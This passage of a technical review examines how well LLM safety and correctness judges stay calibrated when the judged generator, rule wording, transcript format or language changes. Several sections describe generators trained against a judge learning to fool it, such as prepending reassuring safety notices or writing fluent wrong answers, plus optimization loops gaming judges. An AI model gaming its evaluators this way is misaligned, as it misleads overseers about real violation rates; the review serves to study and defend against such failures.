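The subject of the request seems to have had a larger effect. When the team kept only the 41 requests the judges did best on, average accuracy rose to 70%. But they used the same labels to choose those requests and to score the judges on them, so some of the increase comes from selection. The team also reports differences between broad categories of harm, and worries that safety tests favour the harms that judges find easy to recognise.

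All of these results concern verdicts, not probabilities. For JailJudge, the paper also reports how well the scores ranked outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack. Scores like these barely separate violations from compliant outputs, so recalibration could do little more than give nearly every output a probability close to the base rate.

### What style alone can do

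Generators in these studies differ in style, content and often the prompts they answered, so the results don't show which of these differences misled the judge. *Know Thy Judge* kept the content the same when rewriting answers as stories, in the experiment mentioned in the previous section. People relabelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals for all of the stories and 99% of the answers rewritten as news.

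The sample was small, with 50 unsafe and 50 safe answers. The share of violations that HarmBench's judge missed rose by 0.24, or 12 answers. For WildGuard, the paper's text gives a rise of 0.12, but its table shows a rise of only 0.10 (five answers), from 0.02 to 0.12. News style caused HarmBench's judge to miss six more violations and hardly affected the other judges' miss rates.

Story style also made three of the four judges raise fewer false alarms. HarmBench's judge flagged 22% of the safe answers in their original form and 14% when they were rewritten as stories. It had become more lenient with both harmful and safe answers. If 20% of a generator's outputs were violations, story style would barely change the chance that a flagged output was a violation, from 50% to 53%, but it would raise the chance that a passed output was a violation from 3.7% to 9.5%.

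Few chatbots answer in the style of a novel, so these figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary difference in style. Smaller habits, such as how a model refuses, can also matter. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 flagged refusals that named the harmful topic, such as a reply declining to help make a firearm untraceable. Llama Guard 3 flagged 124 of 840 outputs from one generator, OLMo-Instruct, while a judge based on Qwen flagged 48. Refusals may explain only some of that gap, because the two judges also apply different standards of harm. Still, Llama Guard 3 would raise more false flags on a generator that restates the request when it refuses than on one that simply declines.

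### A guarantee that held on unseen generators

The best evidence that a calibration can hold when the generator changes comes from *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024). Its judges predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, or abstain. The method is designed to guarantee that people will agree with at least a chosen share of the predictions they make.

The procedure meets this guarantee by setting a threshold on the judge's confidence. Using 500 comparisons with human labels, it starts from a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it calculates the highest disagreement rate plausible given the labels, and it stops before that rate exceeds the limit. If a cheap judge's confidence is below its threshold, the comparison goes to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge's confidence is also too low, the procedure makes no decision. The guarantee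 can fail for at most one calibration set in ten.

That guarantee assumes that the calibration labels and the later comparisons come from the same distribution. To break this assumption, Jung and colleagues split comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, into two groups with no chatbots in common. They set the thresholds on one group, tested them on the other, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits.

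| Promised agreement | Average agreement | Comparisons decided | Runs that kept the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

At every promised level of agreement, the judges reached that level in more than 90% of runs, but they decided fewer comparisons. At a promised agreement of 85%, they decided 55.4% of comparisons, compared with 63.2% when the same chatbots could appear on both sides.

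This is consistent with the variation in ECE, because the guarantee is a much weaker requirement than calibration. It requires only that the average rate of agreement with people, across all decisions above the threshold, stay high enough. Suppose half of those decisions have a confidence of 95% and half 75%, and that these figures are accurate on the old generators, so people agree with 85% of the decisions overall. If people agreed with 85% of each half on a new generator, every probability would be off by 10 points, but the promise of 85% would still hold. The confidence scores don't need to be accurate at the start, as long as higher confidence generally means higher agreement. On a different set of chatbot comparisons, the authors' own confidence measure had an ECE of 9.5% with GPT-4-turbo as the judge.

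The test also involved a smaller shift than most real changes of generator. Random division gave the two sides chatbots of similar age and quality, whereas an operator usually moves from older models to a newer one. Each side also contained several chatbots, so one unusual model would have had a limited effect on the average.

Another advantage of judging preferences rather than compliance is that the base rate is more stable. If the order of the two answers is random, the first is better about half the time, whichever chatbots wrote them, but the base rate of compliance can fall by a factor of ten from one generator to the next.

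For that reason, a promise about agreement could hold for a compliance judge and still be of little use. In the previous section's example, 90% of the judge's verdicts were correct on both generators, although the second broke the rule a tenth as often as the old one. A promise of 90% agreement would have held for both, even though most of the judge's flags on the second generator were false alarms.

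## What happens when the generator is newer, stronger, related to the judge or trained against it?

A new generator is often stronger than the old one. It may also come from the same model family as the judge, and its developers may have used the judge's scores to train it. Most experiments on these changes use mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so the "violation" is usually a wrong answer.

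### Newer and stronger generators

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, tested whether judges trained on older models' answers can still assess answers from newer models. They sampled 20 answers per question from each of several open models on DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style problems. The weak models, such as Gemma 2 9B, solved 17 to 26% of the problems, and the strong ones, such as Gemma 3 12B, solved 42 to 50%.

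Each judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer from the same generator and had to pick the correct one. It got credit only if it picked correctly in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The weak and strong test sets used the same questions, and no judge assessed answers from its own base model.

The team trained three base models in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a judge to imitate correct judgments written by GPT-4o. Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches it to favour GPT-4o's correct judgments over its incorrect ones. The third method combines the two. These are the accuracies, in percent, on questions the judges had not seen in training:

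| Base model | Training | Weak-trained judge, weak answers | Weak-trained judge, strong answers | Strong-trained judge, weak answers | Strong-trained judge, strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 42.2 |
| | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| | both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
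| | both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 24B | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| | both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Singh and colleagues define future-proofing as the accuracy of a judge trained on weak answers when it judges strong answers, minus its accuracy on weak ones. In all nine cases, accuracy was lower on strong answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on strong answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The paper's text lists the largest gain under the 24B judge trained with DPO, but its table lists that gain under Ministral with both methods. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice set that depends more on knowledge, the losses were 0.1 to 1.8 points. Each test set had about 2,500 pairs, so chance could produce a difference of one or two points.

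The same base models without any judge training also did worse on strong models' answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. They lost 3.5 points on average and the trained judges lost 3.6, so outdated training data does not seem to be the main cause. Strong models' answers seem to be harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes are less obvious. An operator who prompts a general-purpose model to act as a judge should therefore expect a similar loss.

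New questions could reduce a judge's accuracy more than new generators do. The strong-trained 24B judge that used both methods was right 81.3% of the time on fresh answers to questions from its training set, but 71.1% on unseen questions. A calibration set that reuses a judge's training questions would therefore overstate its accuracy on new ones.

These results measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the judge's probabilities stay calibrated. If a judge is as confident about strong answers as about weak ones, a fall in accuracy makes it overconfident by about the size of the fall. If its confidence falls along with its accuracy, it can stay calibrated. Comparing pairs also hides any change in base rate, as in Jung and colleagues' test.

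In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), four judges assessed single answers to school mathematics problems from two generators, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. All four were worse at separating right from wrong answers for the larger generator. For a Qwen2.5 judge with 3 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.84 on the smaller generator and 0.81 on the larger one. At a threshold that accepted 80% of the right answers, this judge accepted 27% of the smaller generator's wrong answers and 36% of the larger one's.

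Even so, an accepted answer was probably more reliable if it came from the larger generator. Early in Wang's training runs, the smaller generator's sampled accuracy was close to a quarter and the larger one's was close to a half. At exactly those rates, half of the smaller generator's accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 31% of the larger one's. Probabilities fitted on the smaller generator would therefore tend to overstate the chance of an error on the larger one, even though the judge misses a greater share of the larger one's errors. A compliance judge's probabilities could likewise overstate the chance of a violation when the chatbot it judges is replaced by a safer one whose remaining violations are subtler.

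### Weaker generators

Operators sometimes switch to a weaker model, for example by sending simple requests to a cheaper one. Singh and colleagues measure backward compatibility by having two judges grade answers from weak models. One judge was trained on answers from strong models and the other on answers from weak ones. The first judge's accuracy ranged from 3.3 points below the second's to 2.1 points above it, and on MMLU-Pro from 0.2 points below to 1.4 points above. A judge trained on recent answers can therefore usually replace an older one with little loss of accuracy.

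The team also took the judges it had trained on weak answers with DPO and trained them further on strong answers. This narrowed the accuracy gap between weak and strong answers for all three judges, but partly because accuracy on weak answers fell. Ministral's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 55.3% on weak answers and stayed at about 55% on strong ones. The 24B judge lost 1.7 points on weak answers and gained 0.7 on strong ones. Only the Llama judge improved clearly on strong answers, by 3.3 points.

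According to the paper's text, further training nearly eliminated the advantage of training from scratch on strong answers for two of the judges, but its table shows that an advantage of 3.7 to 4.3 points remained for all three. The comparison is also uneven because further training lasted one pass through the data and training from scratch lasted three.

A retrained judge needs a new recalibration map even if its accuracy hardly changes. Keeping the old judge avoids this, but its map can still be wrong for a new generator. A weaker generator may break the rule more often, and violation probabilities fitted on a stronger one would then be too low, even if the weaker one's violations are easier to spot.

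### Generators related to the judge

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge one another's answers to 500 prompts. GLM-4-flash gave itself a win rate of 34%, while the judges' average for it was 18%. GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the others did. These gaps do not prove bias, because the other judges could be wrong.

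*Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates self-preference from real quality by taking the score a judge gives each of its own answers and subtracting a reference judgment of that answer's quality. A high score for a good answer then doesn't count as evidence of bias.

Another possible explanation is that a judge that cannot solve a problem might miss the mistake in another model's answer as easily as in its own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge compared each wrong answer with the same better answer, and only its extra preference for its own answer counted as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported.

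Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when they hid the source of each output. But outputs scored higher when labelled as the judge's own and lower when labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. An operator can avoid this effect by leaving authorship out of the judge's prompt, both when calibrating the judge and when using it.

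Even without self-preference, a calibration set from another family can overstate a judge's sensitivity on a generator from its own family, because the two related models may have the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the violations that fall within its knowledge and 50% of those that fall outside it. If a quarter of the violations in the calibration set fall outside its knowledge, its sensitivity on that set is 0.80. If three quarters of the related generator's violations do, sensitivity falls to 0.60. Any self-preference would lower the violation scores further. In the previous section, Llama-Guard's F1 score was lowest on Llama 2's outputs, which fits this account but has other possible explanations.

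These studies mostly compare answers for quality or correctness, so how large the effect is for rule violations is unknown.

### Why training against a judge spoils its scores

Developers often use a judge's scores to improve a generator. The simplest method is to sample several answers and release the one with the lowest violation score. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to produce well-scored answers more often.

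Suppose a judge gives only two scores to 1,000 outputs. It gives 0.04 to 500 of them, 20 of which are violations, and 0.36 to the other 500, 180 of which are violations, so it is calibrated at both scores. Of the 1,000 outputs, 25 begin with a reassuring safety notice, to which the judge always gives the lower score, and 20 of these 25 are violations.

Selection alone does limited damage. If the operator draws ten answers at random from this pool and releases one with the lowest score, about 4% of released answers are violations, just as the score promises. The judge misses all of them, because selection has removed the violations it would have caught. (Real prompts differ, and on a prompt that provokes many violations, the lowest-scoring answer is riskier than its score suggests.)

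Training a generator against the judge can break the link between the judge's score and the violation rate. Outputs with a safety notice always earn the low score, while other outputs earn it only about half the time, so training makes the notice more common. If half of all outputs come to use the notice and nothing else changes, about three quarters of outputs will earn the low score, but the violation rate will stay the same.

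| Per 1,000 outputs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a safety notice | 25 | 500 |
| Outputs scored 0.04 | 500 | 744 |
| Violations among them | 20 (4%) | 400 (54%) |
| Outputs scored 0.36 | 500 | 256 |
| Violations among them | 180 (36%) | 92 (36%) |
| Average score | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| True violation rate | 20% | 49% |

The judge's scores indicate that violations fell by two fifths, but they actually more than doubled. Before training, the safety notice was too rare to noticeably affect the average among responses given the low score, so a calibration check would not have revealed the problem. Training made the judge's mistake common because including the notice reliably earned a good score.

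### What happened in training runs

Wang measured this effect by training the two Qwen2.5 generators to maximize a fixed judge's probability that their answers were correct. Before training, Wang used answers from the same two generators to correct each judge's scores with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the log-odds. Because the correction was fitted to these generators, only their training could make it out of date.

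Across 12 combinations of judge and generator, the judges initially accepted 16 to 56% of wrong answers. Late in training, they accepted 47 to 99%. These are the results for the smaller generator with six of the judges:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, late in training | Test answers correct, before | Test answers correct, after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
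| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 99% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% | 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 89% | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% | 33% |

The 3B Qwen judge accepted 57% of test answers before the generator was trained against it and 91% afterwards, although the share of correct answers fell. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, at most 58% of the answers it accepted were correct before training, and at most 27% afterwards.

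The wrong answers that fooled the judges were usually fluent. In one, the generator correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge gave this answer a calibrated 0.82 probability of being correct.

Wang also repeated the training with a reward for answers that were actually correct. The larger generator's test accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. The judges therefore don't explain why the smaller generator failed to improve. They probably did cause its accuracy to collapse where it did, since its accuracy ended at 32% when only correct answers were rewarded.

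Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a better outcome in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They work at FuturixAI, which built the judge they tested. The judge is based on a Qwen model of about 27 billion parameters, with an added component that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers. They fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then kept the scaling fixed while training a Qwen3 generator with 1.7 billion parameters.

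Over the 25,600 answers the generator produced during training, the judge's expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.4%, and the gap between its scores and the truth did not grow. The generator's accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave about the same accuracy, 76.9%. This suggests that a recalibration map fitted on other models' answers can remain useful on a new generator even as training changes that generator.

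This was an easier test than Wang's because the judge was about 15 times the size of the generator, training lasted only 100 steps, and a small penalty, which Wang did not use, discouraged the generator from moving far from its original behaviour. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge also became overconfident when they trained the generator on 1,758 problems chosen because it had mostly failed them. The judge gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Some of this error may come from the low base rate of correct answers on these problems.

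Operators who never train a model can run into the same problem when they choose prompts by the judge's scores. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that a standard optimization loop learned to game a judge configuration shipped with a software framework by changing how candidates presented themselves to the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that research on automated prompt optimization largely assumes the scores are trustworthy.

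In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) use "proxy gaming" to mean improving a score by exploiting the evaluator's weaknesses. When they detected and corrected for it, the rate at which people preferred the language model's answers rose by 8.3 percentage points. The same approach reduced gaming by 54.6% in their reinforcement learning environments. The rise in human preference suggests that the judge had been giving higher scores for qualities that people did not value, though it does not show how far off the judge's probabilities were.

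### Do stronger judges solve the problem?

Wang provides the best evidence that stronger judges help when the generator is trained against them. Judges with a higher AUROC before training accepted fewer additional wrong answers by the end of training, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over the 12 combinations (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B judge also took longer than the 1.5B judge to reach a moderate level of error. With the smaller generator, it took about 49 steps, compared with about 14 for the 1.5B judge.

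An alternative theory is that the outcome depends on how far the judge's ability exceeds the generator's. Wang tested this by comparing two combinations. The mediocre 3B judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5B generator than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B generator, yet training fooled the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner. However, 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

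A judge's size is an unreliable guide to its strength. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller generator's wrong answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that calibration also depends on how the score is obtained. When they read token probabilities from the same Qwen base model, with the same correction, ECE during training was 14.1% instead of 7.4%.

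Stronger judges do not clearly handle a new generator better. Singh and colleagues' 24B judges were usually more accurate than the smaller ones, but their losses on strong answers covered the whole range from 0.9 to 6.2 points. Self-preference may even increase with size. After Roytburg and colleagues' correction, it rose from 3 percentage points for the 3B Qwen2.5 judge to 19 points for the 72B judge on a set of general-knowledge questions. The 72B figure is based on only 50 wrong answers, but other Qwen sizes followed the same trend.

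The judge also has to be good at the particular task. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* tests a defence in which the judge answers the question before it sees the candidate's answer. On a task the judge could not solve, the defence made the results worse in both runs. In one run, the share of correct answers among the final candidates equalled the score of the judge's own answer, which suggests that the loop learned to reproduce the judge's mistakes. Similarly, a general-purpose model that does well on mathematics may still be a poor judge of compliance with a rule about medical advice.

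Adding more judges also has limits. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that developers can train a system against any automated safeguard, including a panel of judges, and that only human judgment stays outside the training process. But human labels can also influence training if a team uses them to correct the judge and then trains the generator on the corrected scores. To measure how training has affected a judge's calibration, an operator needs labels on the trained generator's outputs that were not used, even indirectly, to train it.

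## Does calibration carry over to reworded rules, agent transcripts and other languages?

Calibration can also fail even if the judged model stays the same. An operator might reword a rule, apply a judge calibrated on chats to agent transcripts, or open the service to speakers of another language. Each change gives the judge inputs unlike those in its calibration set.

### Rewording a rule without changing its meaning

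*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) sets three requirements for a safety judge. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning should not change the verdicts. Making the policy more lenient should change some verdicts, but only from unsafe to safe. Any remaining instability should occur in cases where people also disagree.

The judges read all or some of 500 agent transcripts, 300 from the ASSEBench benchmark and 200 from the R-Judge benchmark. The policy listed six kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as sharing a user's data without authorization. A language model reworded the policy by changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms or moving exceptions to the front. The team used a rewrite only if all three annotators agreed that it kept the meaning.

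Even with random sampling switched off, a judge can give two verdicts on the same prompt. The team therefore ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the rate of disagreement from the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite. The figures are percentages of verdicts:

| Judge | Disagreement between identical runs | Extra changes, all three rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changes, strict to lenient policy |
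|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0 |

In one case, an agent republished an article from a public-health website. DeepSeek passed this three times under the original policy, then flagged it on copyright grounds after the policy was reworded with synonyms. Gemini's figure leaves out malformed replies, and counting each one as a changed verdict would raise it to 26.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier-scale judge, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than when it reread the same prompt.

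On the third requirement, the paper reports that 18 to 43% of the changed verdicts concerned clear cases and rewrites that kept the meaning. Three of the five rewrites kept the meaning, the other two shifted it slightly, and half to three quarters of the cases were clear. Changes scattered at random would therefore fall into this category 30 to 45% of the time, so the reported share is less worrying than it sounds. The results on clear cases alone are better evidence. There, rewording still changed 2.7 to 6.5% of the four smaller judges' verdicts beyond their usual disagreement.

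Weng and colleagues measured verdicts rather than probabilities. A score can change a lot without crossing the threshold, so their counts may miss some of the damage to calibration. Even a few changed verdicts can matter if violations are rare. In the earlier example, the generator broke the rule in 2% of outputs, and 18 of the judge's 116 flags per 1,000 outputs were correct. If a new wording added 36 false flags, the share of correct flags would fall from 15.5% to 11.8%.

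A judge's stability under one policy does not predict its stability under another. With a second policy, the extra changes rose from 1.1% to 6.1% for GPT-5.4-mini and fell from 3.6% to 0.5% for Claude Haiku. When the team later repeated the original test, Gemini's figure fell from 7.6% to 3.2%, possibly because Google had updated the model.

### Changing how strict the rule is

The last column of the table shows how verdicts changed when the team replaced a strict policy, under which judges had to treat doubtful cases as unsafe, with a lenient one. Of the 516 verdicts that changed, all but one went from unsafe to safe, so the judges did follow the policy. Switching policies changed 32 to 71% of verdicts, while rewrites that kept the meaning changed at most about 10% beyond the usual disagreement. These figures contradict the paper's claim that judges react about as strongly to such rewrites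 as to real changes.

A bigger concern is that the judges seem to have changed too many verdicts between the two policies. ASSEBench gives each transcript one human label under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard, and the two differ for only about 10% of transcripts. Yet the four smaller judges changed 30 to 68% of their verdicts on transcripts where the two labels agreed. If those labels are correct under both policies, each change means the judge was wrong under one of them, so its error rate on these transcripts, averaged over the two policies, is at least 15 to 34%, depending on the judge. This is a rough estimate because the annotators applied ASSEBench's standards, not the wording that the judges received.

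Changing a rule's strictness also makes some calibration labels outdated. An output that broke the strict rule may comply with the lenient one, so someone has to relabel at least the borderline cases before the operator can check calibration again.

### From chat answers to agent transcripts

An agent transcript records a user's request, the agent's actions and the results its tools return. Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard each read a prompt or a response, according to *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), while newer guards such as AgentDoG read whole transcripts.

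Agent transcripts require a different kind of judgment because the same action, such as deleting a folder, may be compliant in one transcript and a violation in another, depending on what the user authorized. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) prompts its judge to decide whether the agent stayed within that authorization and, separately, whether it did anything unsafe even at the user's request. The prompt also cuts off the background material at 8,000 characters, so the judge may not see the sentence that gave permission.

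A judge calibrated on single chat responses can become miscalibrated on agent transcripts simply because they are longer. Suppose an operator runs the judge on every step and flags the whole transcript if any step is flagged. If the judge's specificity is 0.9 per step and its errors are independent, a compliant 30-step transcript has only a 4% chance of passing (0.9^30). The base rate of violations also rises with length. If each step independently has a 2% chance of breaking the rule, 45% of 30-step transcripts contain a violation.

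Published results show that accuracy often does not carry over. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that guards built for chat content generally perform poorly on agent benchmarks, particularly when the verdict depends on tool use or on several steps together. A version of AgentDoG trained on transcripts had a higher F1 score than its base model on whole transcripts but a lower one on single actions. The paper's own guard had similar F1 scores on both, 83.3% and 84.1%.

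These results measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the guards' probabilities stay calibrated. The transcripts in such tests can also be short. The median in Weng and colleagues' sample was 624 tokens, about the length of a detailed chat answer, so their findings may not apply to agents that work for hours.

### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy in other languages

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration directly in different languages. It tested 25 decision models, which developers fine-tune to give a probability for each possible answer to a question. Guardrails and similar software apply a threshold to those probabilities. The paper compared English with 13 other languages on matching items, including tests of toxicity and harmful requests.

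The first two columns of figures show the average change from English, in percentage points. The last column shows the accuracy of accepted answers, using a threshold chosen so that 95% of accepted answers in English are correct.

| Language | Accuracy | Confidence | Accuracy at the English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
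| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Vietnamese | −2.6 | −1.4 | 93.3% |
| Indonesian | −2.3 | −0.8 | 93.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| Russian | −2.0 | −0.8 | 93.4% |
| French | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.5% |
| Spanish | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.4% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |

In Tamil, the share of wrong answers among those accepted rose from 5% to 10%. Results on the safety tasks were worse than average, with accuracy falling by 4.3 points and confidence by only 1.3. In Swahili, overconfidence on these tasks grew by 11.6 points. That figure is based on few texts, because the team used at most 100 items per benchmark in each language.

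Du and colleagues measured guards' confidence in the answer they chose. Overconfidence in "safe" understates the chance of a violation, while overconfidence in "unsafe" overstates it, so the study's averages do not show whether a compliance judge would understate or overstate that chance.

In some cases, the judge's base model matters as much as the language. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. Two models from the same developer lost 15.0 and 3.0 points. One judge's good result in Tamil is therefore weak evidence of how another judge will perform.

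*Zuse* (2026), which presents a decision model for European languages, found that calibration varied more by task than by language. The model was overconfident on general-knowledge questions and underconfident on grammar. Across languages, the gap between average confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and sampling noise alone would produce about 1.4. This fits the table above, in which overconfidence grew by less than one point in French, Spanish and German. Adding German to an English service is probably less likely to harm calibration than adding Tamil.

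Setting a new threshold for each language helps. Du and colleagues brought the accuracy of accepted answers to 93.7% with 50 labelled items per language, and to 94.7% with 200. But to reach 95% accuracy, the models could accept only 60% of answers in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. Confidence also separated right from wrong answers less well in Tamil than in English, with an AUROC of 85.3% compared with 89.5%, and changing the threshold cannot improve that. Fitting a separate temperature for each language on 500 items lowered the average ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%.

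### Translated tests can hide the loss

Many multilingual tests are translations of English ones, and the translation method affects the results. On human translations, Du and colleagues' models lost 4.1 points of accuracy and their overconfidence rose by 1.9 points. On translations by a language model, they lost only 0.6 points of accuracy and did not become more overconfident.

Those two sets contained different tasks and languages, so the team also compared human translations of items from two benchmarks with a language model's translations of the same items. The models did better on the language model's translations in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language. On reading comprehension in Tamil, the loss was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the language model's. The models probably did better because a language model stays closer to the English original than a human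 translator does.

Accuracy on safety tasks fell by 15 points in Swahili but only 5 in Tamil, although Tamil was the weaker language overall. People translated the Swahili toxicity items, while a language model translated the Tamil ones, so the Tamil figure is probably too favourable. Human translation can also introduce errors. If a translator softens an insult and the item keeps the label given to the English original, a judge that correctly passes the translation is counted as missing a violation.

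*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids translation by generating 51,000 training and test items directly in 13 language settings, using rules from regional AI regulations. But language models both wrote and labelled the texts, and the team kept an item only if at least four of five models agreed. Human annotators agreed with 81.6% of the labels in a sample. The rules also differ between languages, so if a guard does worse in Korean than in Dutch, the cause could be either the language or the rules. The paper compares guards by F1 score, which does not measure calibration.

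*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) concludes that no existing safety benchmark is natively written, comparable across languages and sufficiently unambiguous.

### Is the judge weaker, or does the generator break the rule more often?

More studies have measured how often judges agree with people in each language. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI safety institutes had a language model judge answers from Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, and human annotators then labelled the same answers. The judge disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. It disagreed on no more than 5% in each of the other four languages, which included English and Swahili.

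The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful content, which the judge often passed. Most languages had few annotators, though, so some of the variation may come from differences between annotators.

*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) found that, of four languages, Qwen Guard and Gemma Guard matched human labels least often in Swahili. Qwen Guard matched them on 100% of answers in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. Gemma Guard matched them on 88% in Korean, 80% in Bengali, 76% in Telugu and 64% in Swahili. But the annotators read every answer in a Korean translation by GPT-5, so translation errors may explain part of the gap. The study also used only 50 prompts per language.

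Other results are more encouraging. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Qwen-Guard agreed with people on about 93% of answers from models that read images, averaged over ten languages. In *TRACE* (2026), all 18 guards had higher F1 scores on the Chinese reasoning texts than on the English ones, although F1 also depends on how many violations each set contains. The figures from these four studies don't measure calibration.

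A generator can also break the rule more often in one language than in another. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) collected about 315 answers per language from Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o labelled 9 of the English answers and 129 of the Swahili answers unsafe, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 8 and 133. Such a large difference between languages probably comes mostly from the generator, although two judges can share errors.

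If two languages differ only in the base rate of violations, the difference is label shift, and one recalibration map cannot fit both languages even if the judge is equally good in both. If the violation rate were 3% in English and 40% in Swahili, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98 would be correct in 58% of its English flags and 97% of its Swahili flags. An operator who knew both base rates could correct for this. If the judge were worse at reading Swahili, the operator would need labels on Swahili outputs to measure how much worse.

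### How one pooled figure hides opposite errors

When a calibration check pools two languages, opposite errors can cancel, as they did for the two chatbots in the earlier example. One language may also have far more data than another. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 outputs a score of 0.30, and 800 of them are in English.

| | English | Tamil | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs scored 0.30 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
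| Violations | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Share that break the rule | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Error in the score | 5 points too high | 20 points too low | none |

The score looks perfectly calibrated, but an operator who blocks outputs scoring above 0.40 will pass all 200 Tamil outputs, half of which are violations.

When the errors in two languages cancel exactly, the language with fewer outputs must have the larger error. Here, Tamil has a quarter as many outputs as English, so its error is four times as large. A good pooled figure is therefore least informative about the rarest languages in the calibration set.

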